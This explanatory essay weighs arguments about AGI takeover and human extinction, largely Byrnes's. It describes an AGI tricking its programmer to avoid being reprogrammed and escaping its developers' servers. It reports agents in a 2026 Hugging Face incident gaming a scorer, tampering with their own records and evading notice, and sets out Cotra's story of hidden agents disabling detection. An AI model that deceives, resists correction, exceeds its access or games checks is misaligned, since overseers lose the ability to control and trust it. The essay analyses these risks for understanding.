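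Many imperfect measures work well enough. Exam grades are a crude measure of learning, but most students with good grades have learned something. We can't tell from Goodhart's law how far the results will drift from what people wanted, and in the boat example the drift was harmless. To argue from that example to a hostile AGI, Byrnes needs a reason to think that the drift would be in a dangerous direction.

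Byrnes also considers the obvious remedy of making an AGI whose goal is to do what people mean. He thinks this is probably possible, but programmers would still have to write code that produced this goal. They could explain it in English only to an AGI that already wanted to do what they meant. Without one, they might reward the AGI whenever a supervisor presses a button to show that it has done what she meant. The AGI would then be rewarded for button presses however it obtained them, and Byrnes says it could end up torturing people until they press the button.

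### Why very different goals lead to the same behaviour

Suppose an AGI wants to cure cancer. It is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more knowledge, money and influence. It could also make copies of itself to share the work. An AGI that wanted to design solar cells or win at chess would have most of the same reasons to seek these things. This tendency of different goals to favour the same means is called instrumental convergence.

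Byrnes describes what might happen when the AGI sees its programmer open her laptop to give it a different goal. In his model of the brain, the system proposes thoughts and keeps the ones that are rated well. The thought "I'll let her reprogram me" is rated badly and discarded because it leads to a future where a cure is less likely. "I'll trick her into leaving me alone" leads to a future where a cure is more likely, so the AGI keeps that thought and begins to work out the details.

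An AGI could try to stay alive without a survival instinct if it needed to survive to achieve another goal. Byrnes compares it to someone who is old, ill and exhausted, but refuses to die until he has finished his novel.

An AGI has reason to seek power and resources only if it cares about what the world will be like in the future, especially weeks, months or years ahead, because these take time to become useful. Byrnes calls desires about the future consequentialist preferences. The discount factor γ from the critic's update rule can show why the time matters. Suppose a system can either earn 1 unit of reward every day, or spend the first day acquiring more computers, earn nothing that day, and then earn 2 units every day afterwards.

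Carry on as before: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

Get more computers first: 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 per day, carrying on as before is worth 10 and going after the computers is worth 18, so the system should go after the computers. If γ is 0.4, the values are about 1.67 and 1.33, so it should carry on as before. The better choice changes at γ = 0.5. The system pursues the same reward in both cases, but it seeks more computers only if it gives future reward enough weight.

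Byrnes has two objections to building an AGI with no preferences about the future. The smaller one is that developers might try and fail, because they don't know how to give an AGI the preferences they intend. His main objection is that they might succeed and find that the AGI did nothing of note, since "it's hard to get things done except by wanting things to get done." He argues that a less careful company would then build an AGI that did want things, and would outcompete the more careful developers.

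The last step depends on competition, as does Byrnes's argument against an AGI that knows only mathematics. LLMs also complicate the claim that a system must want results to get them. They now do a great deal of useful work, and Byrnes thinks they do it mainly in ways that don't involve wanting results.

Byrnes also rejects the opposite extreme, that a powerful AGI would care only about future results. People have other kinds of preference, such as an unwillingness to break a promise even when breaking it would benefit them, yet they still achieve a great deal. For example, a novelist who badly wants to finish his book will usually not kill his landlord to avoid eviction. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture of preferences, if somebody worked out how to give it one.

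Instrumental convergence is a strong argument that an AGI with long-term aims would have reasons to take power. It is a weaker argument that the AGI would act on them, because that would depend on what else it wanted. The most useful additional desire would be for people to remain informed, in control and able to switch it off. Researchers call an AGI with this desire corrigible.

### Why developers can't just fix the mistake

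OpenAI's researchers could deal with the boat by turning it off and changing the reward. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop, in which researchers train the system, see what it does, and, if it does something unwanted, edit the reward function or the training environment and try again. He says this is why reinforcement learning produces so many impressive results even though Goodhart's law is everywhere.

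Byrnes expects the loop to fail once a system is good enough at planning around obstacles. An AGI that thinks its programmers may edit it can plan for that. For example, it might behave well during tests while looking for a way out of the company's computers. The programmers would then have no sign that anything needed fixing. He concludes that companies could improve their products for years without making any progress on alignment, and that the danger would then appear suddenly.

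This part of the argument answers the objection that people would notice a misdirected machine. It assumes that the first AI to attempt deception would do it well. Systems will probably be capable of clumsy deception first, and a clumsy attempt would alert everyone. But a warning only helps if developers can find the cause, and they may just train the system until the visible signs go away.

### Why today's chatbots mostly cooperate

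These arguments seem to apply equally to chatbots, yet chatbots are increasingly capable and mostly do what people ask in a sensible way. According to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Shapira arranged a second conversation with Byrnes because a new version of the coding agent Claude Code had surprised him by being so capable and still friendly. *How hard a problem is alignment* gives the properties of LLMs as the main reason its author's estimate of the danger fell.

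According to Byrnes, LLMs get any motives they have from the human text they imitate, which is also the source of most of their abilities. If the text leads the model to expect a polite and helpful answer, it produces one without having to want anything. Byrnes adds that an LLM's code has no clear distinction between expecting the next word to be "a" and wanting it to be "a". People do have this distinction, and they imitate each other because they want to. For example, a teenager who copies a popular classmate's jacket because she hopes to be liked could choose to stop.

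LLMs aren't ruthless because they imitate people, most of whom aren't ruthless. This can't be the full explanation, since human writing also contains many liars and murderers, and developers' later training must help select the better characters. But imitation explains how a system could have decent habits without anyone writing a reward function for decency.

### The argument that reward makes AI ruthless

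In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argued that future AI would not be even slightly nice unless somebody made a conceptual breakthrough. His February 2026 essay on "ruthless sociopath" AI gives the argument in its simplest form, as a conversation with an imaginary optimist who finds the prediction bizarre. Byrnes agrees that it is strange and specific, and accepts that he has to justify it.

He starts from the abilities that an AGI would need. An AI that runs a company for years, or invents a new branch of science, can't be choosing its actions at random, so there must be some explanation for how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice:

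- **Imitation.** The AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does that.
- **Consequentialism.** The AI wants certain things to happen, and searches for actions that will bring them about.

Byrnes thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, so he concludes that a superintelligence would have to rely on consequentialism. This comes from reinforcement learning and planning, which engineers designed to find whatever actions score best. A goal such as "it's good if the human is happy" turns into maximising the probability that the human is happy, and the best way to do that might be to drug her. "It's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying." Byrnes says people who built such systems in the 2010s will confirm from experience that the systems, when they work at all, are ruthless unless somebody takes special care.

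One reader asked how Byrnes knew that there were only two explanations. One reply was that these are the only methods anyone has got to work after decades of trying. Another reader suggested that people also learn from countless small surprises, which is neither imitation nor a search for better results. But learning that a road is closed, for example, doesn't determine where a person wants to go. This kind of learning improves the world-model, and Byrnes is asking what the system uses the world-model for.

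People are a better counterexample, because they are consequentialists in Byrnes's sense and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, and that programmers would have to give an AGI something similar. This is reasonable, but it narrows his conclusion. Consequentialism makes an AGI ruthless only if nothing in its reward function prevents this, so "by default" has to mean "if programmers go on doing what they normally do."

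Byrnes says that almost every reward function in the research literature depends only on what a system visibly does or on what happens in the world, such as winning at chess or balancing a pole. He calls these rewards "behaviorist", after the psychologists who wanted to study behaviour without mentioning thoughts. They can punish a lie that somebody detects, but an undetected lie gets the same score as the truth. Human social drives seem to work differently, since people can feel guilty about things that nobody will ever find out about.

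He believes that behaviorist rewards always lead to severe misalignment in a brain-like AGI. He calls this a bold claim, and it is much harder to establish than the claim that they sometimes do. An AGI that learned to avoid lying because it might get caught could, like some people, develop a habit of honesty that lasts even when nobody is looking. But a company would take an enormous risk by relying on that habit to survive in an AGI that constantly finds new ways to achieve its goals.

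### What reinforcement learning on LLMs changes

Developers increasingly train LLMs with reinforcement learning, especially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. If LLMs now learn partly from reward, their good behaviour might be evidence about reward-driven systems after all.

Byrnes replies that imitation still accounts for nearly all of what LLMs can do. He cites three papers from 2025 that play down the contribution of later reinforcement learning, and the introduction to his interview with Shapira calls that training a "thin layer" of consequentialism. A reader of his essay objected that the layer is getting thicker, so papers from 2025 won't be a good guide for long. The objection has become stronger since then, because LLMs made surprising progress in 2026 in mathematics and programming, the subjects that suit this training best.

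But a thicker layer of reward-based training doesn't clearly favour the optimists. Byrnes's prediction would look worse if LLMs stayed friendly as reward took over from imitation, and better if they became more willing to cheat or break rules to finish a task. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone's permission, which fits the second possibility, but one incident can't show which way the trend is going. Models could also stay pleasant to talk to while becoming unscrupulous about getting high scores.

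Byrnes also argues that it hardly matters for safety whether superintelligence comes from LLMs. Either LLMs keep depending on imitation and never become superintelligent, or somebody modifies them to use consequentialism at full strength and they become ruthless too. To explain why imitation would fall short, he imagines millions of LLMs left alone in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would invent new sciences, but Byrnes doubts that LLMs could do so just by leaving each other notes. He compares it to inventing linear algebra with a series of workers who have never seen any and are each fired after an hour, too soon to absorb the existing ideas and add to them.

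So the LLMs in the box would have to keep changing their weights, and something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes says that errors would pile up without a test of what works, but that a system with such a test would learn more and more from it and less and less from the original human text, until the decency it had picked up from people was lost.

One commenter thought this was probably too pessimistic. Developers already train LLMs to have a particular character, and they could keep doing so while the system learned. The system could also judge new ideas by its existing values, as people do, and check whether it still held those values. The commenter thought this was more than 50% likely to produce AIs that stayed nice, but was less confident about superintelligence.

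Neither has shown what would happen in the box. Byrnes assumes that the early training would fade, while the commenter assumes that developers could keep renewing it. The commenter's proposal faces a version of Goodhart's law, because developers would need some measure of good character and the system would be learning to score well on it. Still, the proposal shows that continued learning alone doesn't make dilution inevitable.

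### Could people raise an AGI well?

As an alternative to a perfect specification, Goertzel has argued for many years that people should teach a young AGI through experience and good relationships, much as they teach a child, so that it comes to share their values. Most children turn out reasonably well even though their parents don't write reward functions for them.

Byrnes thinks this gives parents too much credit. In his view, children become kind mostly because innate drives make them want to fit in and be liked, and crediting parents for this is nearly as odd as crediting them for their children's four-chambered hearts. He accepts that terrible treatment can do lasting damage. But if he is right, a loving home would do little to make an AGI kind if it lacked these drives, because it would treat the lessons as information about how to handle people.

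Byrnes adds in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that a brain-like AGI would keep learning once it was out in the real world, where its programmers couldn't choose its experiences. He expects their influence to fade, as parents' influence often does after a child has lived for years in a distant city, and the AGI to settle into whatever behaviour best suits its drives and surroundings.

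Upbringing must matter more than he sometimes suggests, since people raised in different places grow up with different religions and ideas about duty. But those differences depend on children wanting to belong. Goertzel could reply that the builders should include something like this desire in the design, and then the two would largely agree. They would also both face the problem that nobody knows how to write it in code.

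### Is AI easy to control?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a more technical case for optimism in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In an earlier essay, Pope had argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good values do not. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that the earlier essay won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy in September 2023.

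They mainly argue that developers have far more power over an AI than parents or governments have over people. Developers can read and adjust every number in the system, control everything it sees, and repeat an experiment after erasing the AI's memory of it. They also argue that if an AI were secretly planning murder, training would tend to break up the part responsible and reuse it for something that improved performance. If the crude methods available for influencing humans produce mostly decent people, these much better methods should work very well on machines.

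Byrnes (2023) replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that much of their argument might be right for AIs trained like LLMs, but that it wouldn't carry over to a brain-like AGI. Such a system could work out something important without any new input, so controlling what it saw wouldn't control what it learned. It would also keep learning after being tested, so the test results would go out of date. And people can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning process removing it. Byrnes suspects that this is because brains adjust desires by comparing predicted with actual reward, a much cruder method than the one that adjusts every number in an LLM.

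Belrose denied that their arguments depended on LLMs. On this view, developers could test how a system changed by letting it learn in many environments, and could still adjust its inner workings directly. Continual learning might make the system less stable, but the instability would damage its abilities as well as its values, so developers would have a strong reason to fix it.

Belrose is right that a machine copy of the brain's algorithm would be much easier to study than a brain. Researchers could copy and reset it, which is a huge advantage that Byrnes doesn't account for in his example of secret human desires. But being able to change any parameter is less useful if nobody knows which ones to change. Training can remove a murder plot that makes performance worse, but a system that plotted patiently would perform well, so training might not remove its plot. The optimists' argument also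 assumes that continual learning would damage ability and good values about equally, but a misdirected system could become much more capable without its values improving.

Their 1% figure needs more than a technical argument in any case, because careless developers might not use the controls.

### What if reward doesn't become the goal?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it is often a mistake to assume a system rewarded for something will want that thing, or want the reward itself. A reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, but the system doesn't have to know or care about the reward. Many people who know that heroin would feel wonderful have no wish to try it. Similarly, an AGI that received points for helping people might come to care about the people but not the points.

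If Turner is right, developers may not need a perfect reward function. An imperfect one might produce decent values, and instrumental convergence would then help people, because an AGI with decent values would try to protect those values from change.

Byrnes accepts the premise. He distinguishes outer alignment, in which the reward function matches what the designers want, from inner alignment, in which the critic's learned judgements match the reward function. The boat in the lagoon is an example of failed outer alignment. A failure of inner alignment can be as simple as blaming the wrong person. If Tessa punches a man and he thinks she is her identical twin, Jessa, he will be nervous around Jessa afterwards.

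He even thinks that perfect inner alignment would be undesirable. A critic that predicted reward perfectly would assign a very high value to a plan to hack into the reward system and set the reward to its maximum. Designers don't want that, so they have to hope the critic learns something different from the reward.

A system could learn "don't lie," "don't get caught lying," or "get as much reward as possible" from the same history of rewards. These goals lead to different behavior only in situations that the system hasn't met yet. An intelligent system keeps getting into such situations because it keeps having new ideas. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AGIs trained like today's best models could learn to deceive people to get more reward, and could also acquire goals of their own that extend beyond anything in their training.

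Turner's point therefore makes it less likely that an AGI would be a single-minded reward maximiser, and harder to predict what it would be instead. People are an encouraging example, but evolution shaped their innate drives over millions of years of social life.

At first, the AGI's motives are random, and it doesn't know enough to stop anyone from changing them. Later it may be able to prevent such changes, and it will want to unless it has become corrigible by then. The developers have to give it the right values between those two stages. They would be judging their success by the AGI's behaviour, and it might have learned what they were hoping to see.

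## Whether one AGI could gain power over people who outnumber it

Suppose the developers fail, and their AGI wants something that people would try to prevent. There would at first be one AGI and more than eight billion people. People also own the computers it runs on and the power stations that supply them, and they command all the armies. Many readers who accept that an AGI might turn hostile are therefore not worried, because they expect it to lose.

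In this section, an AGI has gained power over people once they can no longer correct or remove it. What it could then do to them, and whether it could survive without them, are separate questions.

### Would it have to outsmart everyone?

Byrnes argues that an AGI could gain power without outthinking the whole of humanity, including all the generals, spies and computer scientists. People who seize power don't have to outthink everyone, he says, because humanity is never all on one side. His examples are Joseph Stalin and Hernán Cortés, who won by making allies, deceiving people and exploiting other people's quarrels.

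The history mostly supports him. In 1922 Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party. His colleagues regarded this as a dull administrative job, but it let him decide who got which post. He sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. By the end of 1929 he had no serious rival in a country of about 150 million people. Lenin had left a written warning that the party should remove Stalin, but the leaders who discussed it in 1924 kept him on, partly because they were more afraid of Trotsky.

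Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec Empire had millions of subjects, but many of them hated paying tribute to it, and the neighbouring state of Tlaxcala had been at war with it for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés and then joined him. When he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies.

But Cortés was also lucky. Smallpox reached the capital in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. Earlier that year the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the city and killed hundreds of his men. He would probably have been defeated if the Tlaxcalans had changed sides. From their point of view, they were using a few hundred foreigners to destroy an old enemy.

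Stalin and Cortés are also examples chosen from people who succeeded, and many others tried and failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them got out alive. The cases of Stalin and Cortés show that one person can come to rule millions, but not how often such attempts succeed.

The comparison with Stalin and Cortés fails most clearly when it comes to recruiting followers. Stalin had power because clerks, policemen and soldiers carried out his orders, and his party told them they should. Cortés claimed to act for a king and could promise his men land. An AGI would start without that kind of political backing, and an official who discovered that his ally was a rogue program would have a very good reason to report it.

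But the official might not find out. An AGI could pretend to be a person, hire people who never asked who was paying them, or advise a politician who thought the program worked for him. Stalin's colleagues didn't think they were helping to create a dictator either. So a good deal depends on how well an AI can win people over, and there is now some evidence on that.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 19,000 text conversations for Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In most of them, an AI or a person tried to change somebody's mind about a political issue. The AIs shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had done about eight hours of paid research. In a separate test, an AI was more than three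 times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. People were also very bad at noticing when the AIs or the human persuaders told them something false.

The AIs' advantage came from writing a lot very quickly. When the researchers held them to human speed and length, they only tied with the debaters, who had by then had extra coaching. The AIs' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The conversations were between strangers, and the donors had only £1 to give. Persuading a colonel to commit treason would be much harder. But an AI could talk to the same colonel every day for a year, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test the effects of repeated conversations.

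The headcount is misleading too, because one AGI could become many. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs wouldn't have to be much cleverer than people to be a threat. If they were about as capable as people, they could still come to outnumber them and control more resources. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one B200 chip could run about two such AIs. With 100,000 chips, as many as OpenAI used to train Astra:

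100,000 chips × 2 copies per chip = 200,000 copies

Byrnes's lower estimate of the computing power each copy needs would allow 2 million copies, but at the very high figure that Carlsmith thought unlikely, the same chips couldn't run even one. Two hundred thousand copies would be far fewer than eight billion people, but they would make up a large organisation whose members never sleep or retire.

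Copies of an AGI might not all be loyal to each other. They would have good reason to cooperate if they all wanted a cure for cancer, but if each wanted its own reward signal to be high, they might betray each other as readily as Stalin's colleagues did.

### Could somebody switch it off?

All these copies would need computers, and the first AGI would presumably run on its developers' server. The developers could keep it there and cut the power if it misbehaved.

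Byrnes replies that capable agents are good at turning a few resources into many. A person who arrives in a new country with a suitcase may own a chain of shops 20 years later. An AGI with an internet connection could earn or steal money, rent another server and copy itself there. Turning off the original server would then do little to stop it.

Each of those steps could fail. Cloud companies want payment and often proof of identity, a large AI needs expensive chips that their owners monitor, and a copy is useful only if it keeps running. AISI has tested AI systems on simplified versions of some of the tasks involved. On one set of 11 tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

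AISI still thought that these models were unlikely to succeed in copying themselves in the real world. They were best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from AISI, adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could copy itself across the internet, or that it would try to. The tests therefore show fast progress on parts of the problem, by models that are now more than a year old.

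They also leave out the person who controls the switch, who has to know there is a reason to use it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is much better evidence about whether that person would know.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the test answers, which early reports said they were after. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

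The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had accessed any OpenAI data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruders were its own agents until 20 July.

Activity had dropped sharply by then, after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once, but it can't have been because OpenAI had discovered the break-in. For about a week, the agents could have been shut down, but nobody knew there was a reason to do it.

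These agents were trying to get a passing mark, not to take over the world or even OpenAI. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They tampered with the records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators collected contained something false, but all of the falsifications the investigators saw were small tests that were easy to notice. METR's list of main findings also doesn't include an agent copying itself to somebody else's computers. OpenAI had started these agents, so it could presumably have stopped them if it had been paying attention.

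OpenAI had also made the test unusually risky. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never intended to release. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, and some of their tasks were probably impossible. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. Most must have been much less serious, or more people would have heard of them, but OpenAI clearly isn't the only company with the problem.

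Outsiders know only part of what happened in July. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report says so. Several people in the LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that an investigation on these terms was too narrow and shouldn't count as independent. The investigators couldn't cover the misuse of OpenAI's own systems, which had started in May and continued after 13 July.

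Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She doesn't mean that a takeover is likely within months. She expects agents to be capable within about six months of the first stage, which is to keep a hidden group of AIs running inside an AI company. The rest of her story goes roughly like this:

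1. The hidden agents interfere with the systems that are supposed to detect them.
2. The company goes on supplying computing power and building better models, and the agents bring those models into the group.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the group effectively runs the company.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the same AI, which makes it possible for the group to seize power by force.

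In this story the AI gains power without having to escape its developers' computers, and they keep it running because it is so useful. This is a better reply to the off-switch objection than Byrnes's, because it doesn't depend on the late stages of self-copying, where AISI found that models do badly. It is also closer to Stalin's rise inside an organisation that could have dismissed him.

But nobody has seen any of the four later stages happen. Cotra's 50% is a personal impression, and it isn't clear what half of a takeover would look like. Companies could also make even the hidden group much less likely by monitoring their agents more closely, as OpenAI says it now does.

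One person who replied to Cotra asked why OpenAI hadn't unplugged the internet. That is a very good question about a hacking test, but a product is harder to disconnect because customers want an agent that can send emails and buy things. Similarly, the people who built Byrnes's AGI on the sea floor would want to read its answers. A company may also hesitate to turn off a system that brings in most of its income. The off-switch gives people a real advantage, but they would have to be willing to use it, and lose money, when they only suspect a problem.

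### Would good AIs stop the bad ones?

A hostile AGI might also have to deal with other AGIs. If most of them were on people's side, they could guard computer networks, investigate suspicious activity and invent defences as fast as a hostile one invented attacks. People deal with clever criminals in a similar way, since many police officers are also clever and the police have more money.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Byrnes argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop out-of-control ones because attacking is easier than defending, the good AGIs would have limited resources, and people wouldn't trust them with the power they needed. He doubts that better computer security, international agreements or a more resilient society would solve the problem.

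Suppose a good AGI in London suspects that a bad one is hiding on a hospital's computers in another country. The good AGI has to persuade its owners, who then have to persuade a foreign government, which has to decide whether to shut down a hospital because of an AGI's suspicion. Meanwhile, the bad AGI can act without anyone's permission. The good AGI might save everyone by breaking into the computers without asking, but people built it not to do that.

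Still, defenders would have large advantages. They would probably start with most of the chips and money, and with the law on their side. They could use AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker reached them. Failed attacks might also give them practice and time to prepare. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that hostile AIs may act while still weaker than humanity, because an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months might prefer a small chance of winning to certain defeat. It might also overestimate its chances. However, Cotra fears that later groups of agents will hide better and that July's warning may have been the last clear one.

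People often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. But a takeover would have many stages, and the defenders might stop it at any of them. Suppose that 100 hostile AGIs each make one attempt, and that an attempt has to get through six stages. If the defenders catch half of the attempts that reach each stage,

chance that a given attempt succeeds = 0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%

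chance that at least one of 100 succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.5^6)^100 ≈ 79%

If they catch 90% at each stage, the second figure falls to about 0.01%. Many attempts can therefore overwhelm a mediocre defence, but a good one could hold against far more than 100. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is unrealistic because attackers might share what they had learned, as OpenAI's agents did, and defenders could repair a weakness after each failure. Byrnes may well be right that attackers have the advantage, but it would have to be large to show that the defence must fail, and nobody knows how large it is.

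The defence also assumes that there are good AGIs, and therefore that somebody has already solved most of the safety problem. If nobody knows how to give a brain-like AGI decent motives, as Byrnes argues, the first ones will all have bad or unknown motives, and adding more of them won't help.

Today's LLMs might be an exception, because they mostly cooperate and already exist. They could monitor a brain-like AGI for its developers even if they were less capable than it, just as an ordinary auditor can sometimes catch a brilliant fraudster. This would also fit Greenblatt's plan to get work out of untrusted AI by checking everything it does. But Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to become far more capable than LLMs, and the plan works less well as that gap grows.

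The July incident offers a little evidence about whether AIs would police each other. METR's report describes one agent that decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, while about 700 others joined in. Even one of the participants, which had found the passwords used in the attack, vetoed a plan to trick people into giving the agents more access. But policing other AIs would mean stopping an attack, which is a much higher standard than staying out of it.

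The investigators also had to use OpenAI's own models to help them read the transcripts, because there was too much material for three people. One of these AI readers failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second one check the first, its review suggested that the first might have been too harsh. They found no specific evidence that either had done this on purpose. But a monitor that plays down bad behaviour is unreliable even if it does so unintentionally, and companies that use AI to monitor AI should at least choose a different model for the job.

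Byrnes concludes that the only workable defences are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, build an enormous defence system, or rely on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that people could not correct them or shut them down. An AGI that always obeys its owners may be too slow to stop a bad AGI, but relying on one that acts without its owners is risky, because people couldn't remove it if it turned out to be bad.

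### What would have to be true for a takeover

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could leave developers unable to steer an AI. They rated the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses. The rating isn't an estimate of how likely the danger is. Deception, persuasion and self-preservation each got the same rating. They rated self-copying only "speculative" because the two studies of it pointed in opposite directions.

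The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it misses the attack on Hugging Face. It also found no study that reliably showed how AI would behave in the real world. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to realistically test the most dangerous abilities, so some of the evidence may stay weak even if the danger is real.

Confidence in the first two conditions is higher in the table than in the review because the table reflects the July incident. An AGI that stayed hidden inside a company, as in Cotra's story, could gain power without meeting the fifth condition.

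| What would have to be true | Support | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts against its developers' wishes without anyone telling it to | Strong | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Separate AIs cooperate with each other | Fairly strong | Agents risked their own tasks to help the group, in one large incident |
| People fail to notice in time | Moderate | OpenAI took about a week, but the agents rarely tried to deceive people |
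| AI wins over the people it needs | Weak | It beats experts in short text conversations, and the effect fades |
| AI copies itself to other computers and keeps running | Weak | Models do well on some simplified tasks and badly at the later stages |
| AI wants lasting power | Mostly theoretical | The agents in July wanted a passing mark |
| Defenders, including good AIs, fail to stop it | Unknown | Nobody has seen a serious attempt |

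## Whether human extinction would need superweapons or robot armies

Many people who accept that an AGI might gain power doubt that it could kill everyone, because they think it would need a weapon that nobody has invented or an army of robots, which they find far-fetched. People on both sides of this argument tend to treat mass death, permanent loss of human control, and extinction as the same outcome, though each would require different physical means.

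Nuclear weapons and contagious diseases already make it possible for an AI to kill a large share of humanity while leaving some survivors. The AI wouldn't need any robots, and it could do this even if it destroyed itself in the process.

If people permanently lost control, they might all stay alive, but they could no longer correct or remove the AI that made the important decisions. The AI wouldn't need robots for this either if people kept running the power stations and repairing the computers, as they have under many rulers they disliked.

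Extinction is much harder to bring about because everyone would have to die. That includes people in submarines and Antarctic research stations, and the 200 or so who live on Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island more than 2,000 km from its nearest inhabited neighbour. To keep running afterwards, an AI would also need machines to do every job it had relied on people to do.

So a good argument that an AI couldn't reach Tristan da Cunha is no comfort to the other eight billion people.

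### Would it need a new weapon?

Stories about AI causing human extinction often feature swarms of microscopic machines or some other technology that only a superintelligence could invent. Sceptics reasonably reply that nobody knows whether such technology would work.

Byrnes thinks the argument doesn't depend on superweapons or robot armies. He says that pandemics and nuclear war, which people already know are possible, might come close to killing everyone. Either would probably leave survivors, such as people on an island that closed its port during a pandemic. A virus can't seek them out, but Byrnes points out that an intelligent agent could.

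The research organisation RAND examined the question in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote it, explained the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe out. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove this, using only dangers that scientists already understand. They chose nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate overheating of the climate.

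The team found nuclear war the least likely of these to kill everyone. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI set off all of them, the team concluded, the explosions, fallout and global cooling would most likely leave people alive somewhere.

A pandemic could kill a larger share of the population, but even an extraordinarily deadly one would leave a lot of people. Suppose it killed 99.99% of humanity:

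8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 survivors

The number of survivors would be roughly the population of San Francisco. Many of them would be in places that had cut themselves off, and an AI would have to find some other way to kill them.

The team thought that ordinary climate change would also leave some habitable places. A deliberate industrial effort to overheat the planet could in principle leave none, but the AI would have to keep a very large operation hidden from international monitors.

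RAND concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and wouldn't happen by accident in any of these scenarios, but it couldn't rule extinction out. Vermeer says that to succeed, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and survive without people for long enough to finish.

RAND and Byrnes disagree less than the tone of their writing suggests. Both think existing dangers would kill most people more easily than they would kill the last few, and that somebody would have to pursue the survivors deliberately. RAND emphasises how hard that would be, while Byrnes has in mind an AGI far more capable than any person. RAND sensibly left out unknown inventions, which nobody can study, so its report is more reassuring about AIs that are roughly as capable as people than about a superintelligence,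 which might find an easier way.

RAND's requirements also suggest that a reckless or confused AI that attacked before it could survive alone would probably cause mass death and then stop working. The survivors would be left to rebuild, but this would still be the worst disaster in history.

### Does it matter what happens first?

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects to the report on the grounds that an AI would find it much easier to kill people after it had taken control. The Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, points out that governments have carried out genocides with very simple technology once they had power over the victims. An AI in that position could order some people to kill others, and if people had permanently lost control, it could take as long as it liked.

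A slow disaster is less dangerous than a fast one if people can use the extra time to respond, for instance by shutting down the factories responsible. RAND's findings are therefore much less reassuring if people have already lost the power to shut anything down, because more time wouldn't help them.

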